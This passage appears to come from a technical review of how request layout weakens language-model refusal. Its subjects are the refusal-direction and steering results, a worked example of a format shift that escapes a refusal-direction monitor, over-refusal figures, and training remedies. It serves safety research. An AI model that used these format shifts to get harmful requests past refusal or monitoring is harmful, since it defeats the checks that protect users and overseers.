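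| Outcome | No steering | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5% | 47.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Made a harmful tool call | 95% | 45% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gave invalid output | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

Moderate steering restored many refusals, while stronger steering mostly broke the output. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which would fit a test on 40 requests. If so, the 47.5% is 19 refusals, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 63%, still far above 5%.

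The steering test has two weaknesses. Pan and colleagues report it only for harmful requests, so it does not show whether the model could again distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more of everything. Also, the Schema Direction points partly away from the refusal direction, so subtracting it adds some of the refusal direction, which tends to increase refusal whatever the layout. Subtracting only the part of the Schema Direction at right angles to the refusal direction would show whether schemas weaken refusal in any other way.

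### A format direction at right angles to refusal

The Zenodo preprint *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* covers requests in JSON, YAML and similar formats. Its "config" direction runs from the average activations for prose requests to the average for structured ones. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction lowered refusal, and stronger steering lowered it further. The config direction was largely orthogonal to the standard refusal directions, whereas the Schema Direction opposed one of them.

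In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is the score along the refusal direction and the second is some feature of the format. The model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2.5.

| Input | Harmful request | Harmless request | Gap in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| After an opposed shift | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| After an orthogonal shift | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | 3 |

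The opposed shift moves the harmful request by (−2, 1), which has a cosine of −2/√5 ≈ −0.89 with the refusal direction. This lowers the request's refusal score to 2, so the model answers it. The shift also makes the harmful request hard to distinguish from the harmless one.

The orthogonal shift moves both requests by (0, 3) and leaves their refusal scores unchanged, so under the rule above the model would still refuse the harmful one. The shift can prevent a refusal only if the decision also depends on the second coordinate. Suppose the model refuses only when the first coordinate minus the second is above 2.5. For the harmful request, that difference is now 4 − 3 = 1, so the model answers it. A monitor that measured only the refusal direction would still give the usual score of 4 and fail to detect the problem.

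The two findings need not conflict. Pan and colleagues changed the tool descriptions around an ordinary request, while the preprint changed the request itself. Also, a shift orthogonal to refusal in one layer can lower the refusal score in a later one, because each layer transforms its input.

The two descriptions could fit the same shift. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of −0.1 would therefore be clearly below the chance range, but the directions would be only about 6 degrees from perpendicular. Cosines also don't measure length. A shift 20 units long with a cosine of −0.1 lowers the refusal score by 2, as much as the opposed shift in the example.

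Computing both directions from the same requests in one model would settle the question. The most useful measurement would be how far each shift moves the refusal score, as a fraction of the normal gap in that score between harmful and harmless requests.

### Competition from a multiple-choice answer

Epifantsev and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when it has to answer with the letter of an option. They used a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and made open-ended versions by removing the options. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the cosine similarity between each input's activations and the refusal direction.

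| Input | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference prompts | About 0.03 |
| Hazardous questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended and usually refused | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | About 0.34 |

The hazardous questions looked almost harmless by this measure when they were written as multiple choice. A format can lower the cosine without weakening the refusal signal if it adds an unrelated component that makes the activations longer. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the activations would have to become about three times as long.

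The researchers also estimated which token the model favoured at each layer. With open-ended questions, the probability of a word that opens a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. With multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of the refusal word stayed near zero.

If choosing a letter competes with refusing, weakening the choice should bring back some refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that contributed most to producing the letters. On questions the model usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter and refusing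 therefore do seem to compete, but these heads explain only a small part of the missing refusals, and the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

Epifantsev and colleagues built their refusal direction from prompts that the model had refused or answered, so it measures the model's tendency to refuse more directly than its recognition of harm. The test therefore does not show that the model failed to recognize the hazard.

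### Text and visual safety neurons

Li and colleagues, who built the VISAFE datasets, looked for safety neurons in ten vision-language models to compare refusal of text with refusal of images. A neuron here is a single number inside the network, and a safety neuron is one that refusal depends on. To test a neuron, the team set it to its average value for safe requests and compared the effect on refusal with the effect of changing control neurons. They repeated the search three times because other neurons can take over when one stops contributing.

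For text, the method found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Together, these neurons accounted for 9 to 33 points of refusal on held-out requests from the same collections and 2 to 21 points on a separate collection. For images, the same method found at most nine neurons per model and none in two of the models. The visual neurons had a median effect of 17 points on images from the original dataset. On new images, their effects were at most 6.3 points and went in both directions, so these neurons may respond to peculiarities of the dataset rather than to harm in general.

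In some models, the text neurons affected the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. For Qwen3.5-9B on one test set, the change in refusals as scored by a judge was 9% as large as the change in stock refusal phrases.

Studying single neurons could miss a signal spread across many of them, so Li and colleagues also looked for directions that separated harmful inputs from safe ones. They measured how much refusal depended on the strongest 5, 50 or more directions. Their main finding is that text safety is concentrated in about 5 directions, while visual safety depends on at least 50. The table shows the percentage-point change in refusal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the model could no longer use these directions. It also shows the change for the same number of random directions.

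| Directions | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |

The text effect stops growing after five directions, at only 5 points, so those directions leave most of this model's text refusal unexplained. The image effect grows by 20 points between 5 and 50 directions, but random directions produce 14 points of growth, so only 6 points are specific to safety.

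Results from two other models support the contrast between text and images more strongly. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, five text directions accounted for 48 points of refusal and fifty for 52. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the image effect grew from 7 to 42 points, while the text effect grew only from 7 to 9. Li and colleagues report no random comparison for either model. The evidence that text and images differ is fairly good, but 5 and 50 only roughly indicate where an effect levels off. Most of the harmful images were photographs, so "visual safety" here means refusing harmful scenes rather than slides or charts.

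### Why readable words can bring back text refusal

If the language network recovers the words from a picture of text, its later activations may resemble those for the typed sentence, and the text safety neurons can respond to them. A photograph of a harmful scene contains no words, so the model has to infer the danger from the objects and how someone might use them.

Li and colleagues infer this from VISAFE-EVAL, in which every model refused pictures of harmful words more often than pictures of harmful scenes when the typed query was neutral. For scenes too, the text neurons accounted for about 20 points of refusal on average. Interfering with the visual neurons changed refusal by only about 5 points on average, and usually raised it.

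The researchers did not report the same measurement for pictures of text with a neutral query. That would test the explanation more directly, because if it is right, refusing requests shown as pictures of text should depend heavily on the text neurons. Models should also refuse almost as often as usual when a request is on a slide with large, legible bullets, but less often when it is in a flowchart whose meaning depends on its arrows.

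### Using text refusal on images

A refusal direction derived from text might help models that can refuse text requests but fail to apply this ability to images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested this by asking models to caption safe and unsafe images. Steering with text-derived directions made the models refuse more unsafe images, but often more safe ones too. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the steered model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

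The cause was an effect of images in general. In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images alike had activations that pointed strongly towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this common component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, then subtracted it:

h centred = h − mean(h for coloured images)

MARS steers an input towards refusal only if its activations, after re-centring, already point towards refusal. The table shows the percentage of images that each model refused to caption.

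| Model | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, with MARS | Safe images, before | Safe images, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. The full method left four models about as accurate on general image questions as before, but Qwen3.5's score fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on one test. Text-derived directions also helped with video, raising the refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% on InternVL3.5.

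The common component may help explain why a blank picture made some models refuse more borderline prompts. If any picture moves the activations towards refusal, it could push a borderline prompt past the refusal threshold while leaving an ordinary one well below it. This is speculative, because the models here almost never refused safe images before steering, and a blank picture made Pixtral and LLaVA less cautious.

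Re-centring subtracts the same vector from harmful and harmless inputs, so it corrects the scores' baseline but cannot restore a lost gap between the two. Researchers could try it on layouts by subtracting the average activations for neutral tables. This would correct a shift that all tables share, but not the damage that Pan and colleagues found with schemas, which moved harmful and harmless requests differently.

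Xiao and colleagues tried a related kind of transfer. They took the average activations for harmful text that models refused and subtracted the average for risky image-text requests that models failed to refuse. Adding the resulting direction raised the tendency to refuse at many layers. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, the increase was much larger for risky requests than for harmless ones. This selectivity is informative because strong enough steering can make a model refuse almost anything.

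They then refined the direction through training, without changing the model. Unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 46.7% to 19.8% on one benchmark of image-text combinations, and from 28.6% to 8.2% on another with the harmful text inside the image. On the first benchmark, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model was not just refusing more. Its score on an ordinary image benchmark also held up, but that is weak evidence because the training used all 217 examples from that benchmark.

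Both studies suggest that these models already have a working refusal mechanism and that harmful images often fail to trigger it. Neither tested charts or forms.

### The same refusal direction in different languages

Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and computed a refusal direction for each language. The directions were roughly parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced harmful answers to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well.

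Models still failed to refuse some harmful requests in other languages, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured this separation in Llama 3.1 8B with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are compact and far apart.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
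| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the best separation and the fewest harmful answers, but the other languages don't follow this pattern. German has the lowest separation score yet is nearly as safe as English, while Yoruba has the second-highest score and is by far the least safe. Weak separation may contribute to the failures, but the score predicts them poorly.

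Layout seems to differ from language in some ways, which is some evidence that it has an internal effect of its own. With tool schemas, the gap between harmful and harmless requests also shrank, but a direction computed from agent inputs separated them better than the chat direction did, so the refusal direction itself had partly rotated. With structured requests, the main change was largely perpendicular to the refusal direction.

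No published study seems to have measured how translation shifts a model's activations in the same way as for schemas. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient model for this, because the studies of schemas, structured requests and languages all used it. Researchers could subtract its average activations for English prompts from those for Thai translations of the same prompts, then compare the result with the Schema Direction and the config direction.

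### How far one direction can be trusted

All these comparisons assume that a single direction summarizes refusal well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to orthogonal. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found one dominant direction and several smaller ones in Llama 3 8B. A format shift orthogonal to the dominant direction could still oppose a smaller one.

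The 11 directions differed, but steering along any of them raised refusal and over-refusal in nearly the same way. Steering can therefore show that a direction can change refusal, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse. This limit applies to the steering results for both the Schema Direction and the config direction.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that steering had the strongest effect in Llama models, a moderate one in Qwen and a smaller one in Gemma. Pan and colleagues computed and steered the Schema Direction only in Llama 3.1 8B, so steering it may have less effect in other models.

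Simple linear measures can also pick up the format instead of the property of interest. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers meant to detect whether a model was being evaluated mostly detected the standard layout of benchmark questions. Layout experiments are especially prone to this problem. Including both harmful and harmless requests in every layout, as Pan and colleagues did, is a good way to guard against it.

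The models studied are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters in Li and colleagues' work. Outsiders cannot read the activations of hosted models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Several strong commercial models behaved almost the same when the notation or layout changed, so they may not have the same internal weakness.

Reasoning models raise another difficulty because they write out their thinking before they answer and can reconsider a request as they do. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. The paper measures activations at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning. A layout study would need both measurements, since a table might weaken the refusal signal at first and the signal might return during the reasoning.

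## Training experiments on data coverage and augmentation

Steering can restore some refusals without changing a model's weights, but developers usually fix gaps in safety behaviour by training on more examples. A model trained to refuse harmful requests in tables might also start refusing harmless tables, or it might still comply with harmful requests in slides. Published training experiments provide a good deal of evidence about over-refusal, but much less about whether refusals transfer to layouts left out of training.

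### Refusals in multiple-choice form

After their multiple-choice tests, Chen and colleagues ran a small fine-tuning trial on Llama 3.1 8B, which had hardly benefited from an extra refusal option. They first trained it only on harmful questions that required it to choose an answer and give reasons, each paired with a refusal. The model then refused harmless multiple-choice questions as well, apparently because it had learned to refuse the format.

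The main trial used 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same form. The table gives results on 60 new harmful questions and 60 new harmless ones.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions that drew a harmful answer | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless questions refused | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 86.7% | 93.3% |

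Harmful answers fell from 39 of the 60 questions to none. That drop is far too large to be chance, although with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Accuracy rose by only four questions, which probably means little. Chen and colleagues give no refusal rate for the model trained on refusals alone, so how much it over-refuses is unknown.

The harmless questions matched the harmful ones in form, but not necessarily in subject. They had correct answers, so they were probably ordinary quiz questions, which a model could distinguish from questions about crime by topic alone. A harmless question that sounds a little suspicious, such as "Which of these locks best resists picking?", would be a harder test.

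The harmful test questions were all in Chinese and in the form used for training. Chen and colleagues already had the same kind of question in six other forms and in English, so testing transfer would have taken little extra work. Without that test, the trial shows only that examples in a given form can restore refusal in that form. The character-rewriting experiment by Li, Sovrano and colleagues had a similar result. Training on refusals in plain text barely helped with rewritten requests, while training on refusals in rewritten text helped a lot.

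### Harmless data that resemble the harmful data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* offers an explanation for why refusals spread to harmless requests. Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless, such as "can you help me" or "create a video", and training links refusal to those words as well as to the harmful ones. The paper calls the harmless part of the request a refusal trigger. To collect triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, changing only what made it harmful, and kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o answered.

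This gave them 248 harmless training examples that closely resembled the harmful ones. They compared these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows the results, in percent, of supervised fine-tuning a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refuses.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
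| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary chat prompts refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database questions refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |

The matched examples did much better with about a ninetieth of the data but didn't remove over-refusal. According to the paper's text, refusals of harmless prompts fell below their starting level, but in this table they rose on every test.

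The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the matched data. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems after seeing 22,000 answered instructions has probably had a badly balanced training run. The reinforcement learning version of the experiment looks fairer, because there the general examples caused almost no refusals of mathematics or database questions. The model still refused far fewer harmless prompts that sound harmful with the matched data (57.1%) than with the general data (98.5%). However, it also gave more harmful answers on SorryBench with the matched data (25.3%) than with the general data (8.2%). The researchers counted refusals by keyword throughout, so small differences deserve little weight.

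How closely the examples match seems to matter a lot. Refusals of ordinary chat prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6% when the researchers let each rewrite drop one detail of the original, and to 60.3% when they allowed still looser rewrites.

These experiments varied wording, not layout, but the same idea applies to layout. The grid and headings of a harmful table are harmless in themselves, so a good harmless match would keep them and most of the cells, and change only the content that makes the request harmful. Chen and colleagues' trial gives this some support, because there the form itself had become a trigger. The questions in ChartNet's safety examples are all adversarial, so those examples would need harmless matches of this kind.

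### Transfer from text to pictures

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested in *Modal Aphasia* whether refusal training in text would stop a model from generating unwanted pictures. They used Janus-Pro, which handles both text and images, and let pictures of feet stand in for unsafe content. They first taught the model to draw feet when a prompt contained the phrase "secondary balance units". They then trained it to refuse requests that used ordinary words for feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept other requests.

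The model refused 89% of requests with the ordinary word and 24% of those with the rare phrase, averaged over three training runs. It never refused to draw safe subjects such as a bench. The rates varied a lot between runs, but in every run the model refused less often when the request used the rare phrase.

This is a failure of text-only refusal training, but it is only loosely related to layout, because the requests were typed in both cases and differed in wording. In the paper's other experiments, models that had learned to draw something from a made-up name could rarely describe it in words, so Janus-Pro may not have connected the rare phrase with feet when it processed text. This problem should be much less common with JSON records, which normally use familiar words.

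Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, come closer to a test of held-out inputs. They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, to give the system prompt priority when a user's instruction conflicts with it. For example, the system prompt might require exactly three paragraphs while the user asks for one. The two instructions conflict in half of the 7,192 training examples and agree in the other half. A program checks each answer and assigns the reward.

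The researchers made a second version of the dataset by rendering each user instruction as black text in a picture. They trained separate models on the typed version, on the picture version and on an equal mixture of the two, using 7,192 examples in each case. None of the examples involved harmful requests.

In one safety test, the harmful request is written in a picture. In a harder one, the request becomes clear only when the model combines the picture with the typed text. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a fully harmful answer. Every model except the untrained ones in the first row also received a long system prompt with safety rules.

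| Training | 4B, written in picture | 4B, combined | 8B, written in picture | 8B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no safety prompt | 28.0 | 29.0 | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| None | 13.8 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Typed examples | 9.8 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Picture examples | 8.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Mixture | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Training on typed examples alone gave the 4B model about three quarters of the improvement on the combined test that it got from a mixture of typed examples and pictures. For the 8B model, the share was slightly higher. Training on text therefore transfers considerably to pictures, at least for a general rule about whose instructions take priority, but including pictures in the training data helps further. Training on pictures also transferred to text. It lowered the 8B model's rate of harmful answers on a set of harmful typed prompts from 31.0% to 12.7%, about as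 much as training on typed examples did.

Training on typed examples made the 8B model refuse more harmless requests accompanied by memes. It completed 97.5% of these requests with the safety prompt alone, 91.2% after training on typed examples and 99.0% after training on the mixture. On harmless typed prompts, all three kinds of training lowered the completion rate, by 4 to 14 percentage points, and the mixture lowered it least.

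Exposure to pictures alone did not make a model refuse reliably. Sansoterra and colleagues trained one 4B model on pictures whose instructions never conflicted with the system prompt. It still gave fully harmful answers to 22.6% of requests on the combined test, compared with 5.4% for the model trained on the mixture. Chen and colleagues had found over-refusal after training only on harmful examples. For a new layout, it is therefore safest to assume that training needs both examples the model should follow and examples it should not.

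A third test, which added a decoding step, had mixed results. The untrained 8B model with the safety prompt gave harmful answers to 10.6% of the requests it decoded, compared with 15.3% for the model trained on the mixture. But training reduced the share of requests the model failed to decode from 22.8% to 4.8%. On this test, the safety gain did not keep pace with the improvement in decoding. Something similar could happen if developers teach a model to read spreadsheets or flowcharts more accurately without updating its refusal training.

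The web-browsing results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The 8B model's rate of harmful completions fell from 23.2% with the safety prompt to 18.0% after training on the mixture. All the percentages are multiples of 0.4, which is consistent with a set of 250 tasks. If there were 250, the difference is only 13 tasks. The judge that scored the other safety tests agreed with human annotators only 80% of the time, so differences of a point or two on those tests are also uncertain.

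There is even less evidence on whether safety transfers between structured text formats. *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety on JSON did not carry over to SQL, a language for querying databases. This is an inference from the behaviour of released models, not the result of a training experiment.

### Rendering existing safety data into other layouts

The simplest remedy is to convert existing safety data into other layouts. A program could turn each harmful prompt into a JSON record, a table and a slide, and keep the original refusal as the target response. It would do the same with harmless prompts and their answers, so nobody would have to decide again which requests are harmful.

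Sansoterra and colleagues trained on a mixture of typed text and plain pictures of text, with each example in only one of the two formats. This mixture still gave the best results on most of the safety tests, so developers may not need to include every request in every layout in their training data. It is still unclear whether the same approach works for refusals in tables, forms and slides, because the training pictures all had one font and one simple arrangement, and the training task was not refusal.

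Some conversions are harder than others because they can remove words from the request. Splitting the frozen Python request across table columns removed its "How do I", and a harmful request could lose the words that made it harmful. Training on the converted item would then teach the model to refuse something innocuous. A person or a model has to check a sample of the conversions.

If the application expects JSON, the refusals in the training data should also fit its schema, for example as a "decline" value with a short explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that deployed systems offer states such as declining a request or passing it to a human reviewer.

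A model can also learn formatting patterns produced by the conversion program. If every harmful slide has the same font and blue title bar, the model might associate refusal with the template. Varying the templates and using them equally for harmful and harmless requests should reduce this risk.

### Training for the same behaviour across matched pairs

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour on one version of an input as the target for another version. The developer gives the model a request as a sentence and as a table, and the loss grows with the difference between the two responses. If the model already refuses the request as a sentence, no one needs to write a refusal for the table.

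*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can work well for improving a model's ability. The paper studies giving models long documents as pictures, which saves computation because the pictures take fewer tokens than typed text. But models understand the pictures less well. On a benchmark of long documents, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6 with typed text and 35.1 with pictures of the same text.

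In one of their methods, the model first writes a response y to the picture. At each token, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives when it sees the picture with those it gives when it sees the typed text. Applied to a table and a sentence, the loss would be

Loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | table, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | sentence, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies. It refuses the sentence with probability 0.9 and the table with probability 0.3. The divergence is then

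0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) ≈ 1.03

If training raises the probability of refusing the table version to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The same loss also guards against over-refusal if the data include harmless pairs, because when the model answers a harmless request written as a sentence, training pushes it towards answering the same request in a table.

Another of their methods uses preference training and needs fewer resources. It treats the model's response to the typed text as better than its response to the picture.

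The two methods raised the overall score on pictures to 54.0 and 53.8, close to the score with typed text. On finding facts in a document, however, the best trained model scored 89.3 with pictures, well below the original model's 99.2 with typed text. On reasoning, both trained models scored higher than the original model did with typed text. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from practice at the benchmark's kinds of task rather than from closing the gap between pictures and text.

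The result most relevant to layout comes from a test in which Liang and colleagues changed the font, size, colour and spacing of the rendered text but kept the words the same. Under the strongest changes, the untrained model lost 14.9 points when tested alongside the trained models (9.7 in an earlier test), while the models trained with the two methods lost 2.7 and 2.6. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the responses to typed text lost 5.9 points. Matching behaviour across versions therefore made the model less sensitive to rendering style as well as better at the task.

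The study doesn't test refusal, and changing the font is a much smaller step than turning a paragraph into a flowchart. The method also copies mistakes. If the model complies with a harmful sentence, training will teach it to comply with the table too, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee safety, here or in M-link safety. Liang and colleagues removed examples that the model had answered incorrectly when given typed text. The equivalent for refusal would be to remove every pair in which the model handles the sentence badly, and to generate the targets with a frozen copy of the original model so that behaviour on sentences cannot drift towards behaviour on tables.

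### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Developers could also train a model on the reasons for refusing. A reason such as "This would help someone empty another person's bank account" applies whether the request arrives as a sentence or a spreadsheet. A model that refuses for that reason shouldn't need examples of every layout, which would help because developers can't list them all.

The best evidence that reasons generalize comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which they sometimes misbehaved. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its misbehaviour on the test, even though giving advice is quite a different task. Training on situations like those in the test also improved the test score, but the improvement did not extend to separate audits. Similarly, a model trained on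 harmful requests in tables might improve only on requests in tables. However, the experiments did not vary the layout of requests.

Teaching a model the reasons behind a rule doesn't ensure that it will recognize when the rule applies. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI trained o3 to reason over the company's written content policies. Yet o3's decision on the same request changed with the wording, and its written reasoning shows why. It cited the policy at once when the wording was more suspicious, but when the wording was terse and technical, it described a calculation and never mentioned the policy.

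OpenAI's newer training, which focuses on the safety of the answer, may help with unusual layouts. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal that offers alternatives. In a controlled comparison, this training produced safer answers than refusal training did on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The requests came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and the comparison didn't separate them by layout.

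Sansoterra and colleagues found a different weakness in the untrained 8B model with the safety prompt, which sometimes correctly identified the conflict between the system prompt and the user's request but wrote the harmful answer anyway. On the combined test, the model explicitly considered the relation between the two in 95% of its written reasoning, yet gave fully harmful answers to 11.4% of the requests.

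On present evidence, rendering is the best choice for layouts that a developer can list in advance, because it has the most direct support and is easy to check. Consistency training is attractive when the model already behaves well on requests written as sentences and can read the other layout. Reason-based training might help most with layouts that nobody anticipated, but this is a guess. A developer can also combine the three methods, for example by rendering the request into a table and training on a response that includes the reasons for refusing.

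### A data budget

A developer who wanted 50 harmful examples for each combination of 20 categories of harm and the six layouts of the frozen Python request (sentence, JSON record, table row, flowchart, slide bullet and image of text) would need 6 × 20 × 50 = 6,000 harmful items, or 12,000 items in total with a harmless match for each. Each layout would have 1,000 harmful items, almost five times as many as Chen and colleagues used for their one form.

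If a program converts each request into all six layouts, the developer needs only 20 × 50 = 1,000 different harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Consistency training requires these matched versions. For plain rendering, which doesn't require them, a greater variety of requests might be more useful than six versions of each.

A sparse design leaves some combinations of category and layout empty. Every category could appear as sentences and in two of the other five layouts, with each of those five used for eight categories. For instance, fraud might appear as sentences, tables and slides but never as flowcharts.

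| Design | Combinations filled | Harmful items | With harmless matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 50 examples each | 120 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Sentences and two other layouts per category, 50 each | 60 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Full grid, 10 examples each | 120 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

The sparse design in the second row needs half as much data as the full grid, and its 60 empty combinations can be used to test whether training carries over to combinations the model hasn't seen. Fraud in flowcharts is one of these. If the model refuses it as reliably as it refuses the categories it saw in flowcharts, the full grid was unnecessary. The design will work badly if particular layouts and categories interact. For example, the model might respond unusually to requests for malicious code in JSON, because JSON so often appears next to code. The thin grid in the third row would cover such cases, but with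 only ten examples of each.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tested another way to train on fewer examples. They had about 1,500 adversarial prompts and could train a 7-billion-parameter model on only 50 to 100 of them. They picked prompts whose activations inside the model were as spread out as possible, rather than choosing at random. Each new pick was the prompt whose activations were farthest from those of its nearest neighbour among the prompts already chosen.

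The selection method produced more refusals than random choice at every budget and on both test sets, but only 5 to 37 more out of about 2,000 prompts. The amount of data mattered far more. Going from 50 to 100 examples raised refusals from 141 to 498 on one test set and from 174 to 940 on the other. A developer with little money would probably gain more from adding examples than from selecting them carefully.

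The method might still help developers choose which layouts to train on. If requests in JSON and YAML produce nearly the same activations, a developer could train on one and only test on the other. This is speculation, because the categories in Kang and colleagues' experiment were not layouts.

### A leave-one-layout-out test

To test whether training carries over to a new layout, the developer has to leave one layout out of the training data. With the full grid, each run would train on five layouts, using 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless items, and test on the sixth. Five runs are enough, because released models have already had refusal training on requests written as sentences, and leaving out that layout would reveal little.

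Two reference models serve as comparisons. The first is trained on 10,000 items from all six layouts and shows what direct coverage achieves. The second is trained on 10,000 sentences, including paraphrases, and shows how much of the improvement comes from additional safety training of any kind. If the second model refuses harmful tables as well as the others do, the developer can collect more sentences instead of covering more layouts.

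For each model, let D be the refusal rate on harmful requests in the left-out layout minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The share of the possible gain that transfers is

T = (D for five layouts − D for sentences) / (D for all six − D for sentences)

A value of 0 means the other layouts contributed nothing, and 1 means they were as good as direct coverage. In the following invented example, tables are the left-out layout.

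| Training data | Harmful tables refused | Harmless tables refused | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 60% | 4% | 56 |
| Five layouts, no tables | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| All six layouts | 95% | 5% | 90 |

This gives T = (76 − 56) / (90 − 56) ≈ 0.59. Counting only harmful requests would give (88 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.80, which overstates transfer because part of the apparent effect is a general increase in refusals. When the two reference models differ by only a few points, T becomes unstable, and reporting the three values of D is better.

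The test requests have to be new as well as the layout, because the model might otherwise recognize a request it has already learned to refuse in another layout, such as a slide. With 25 harmful requests per category, or 500 in total, a refusal rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Results also vary between training runs, as they did for Aerni and colleagues, so each condition needs at least three runs. With three per condition, there are 21 runs, 15 with a layout left out and three for each of the two reference models. This is practical with a small open model, preferably one whose earlier safety data are public, since a layout isn't new to the model if its developer already covered it.

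Training on images of text also helps prepare a model for slides, because the layouts are similar, so success on slides would be weak evidence about flowcharts. A stricter test leaves a whole family of layouts out of training, such as all images, or both JSON and tables. The test items should also come from a different source than the training items. If one program draws all the slides, a high score may only mean that the model has learned that program's style, so the test set should include slides, forms and spreadsheets that people made for their own purposes.

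## Converting documents to plain text before judging them

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and convert an unfamiliar layout into a form that safety training covers well. They have a model judge the converted version, then refuse or carry out the original task. For the frozen Python process, a converter would turn the JSON record into the question "How do I end a Python process that has frozen on Linux?" This method needs no retraining on more layouts, and it works with hosted models whose weights outsiders cannot change. But the converted version has to keep whatever made the request harmful or harmless.

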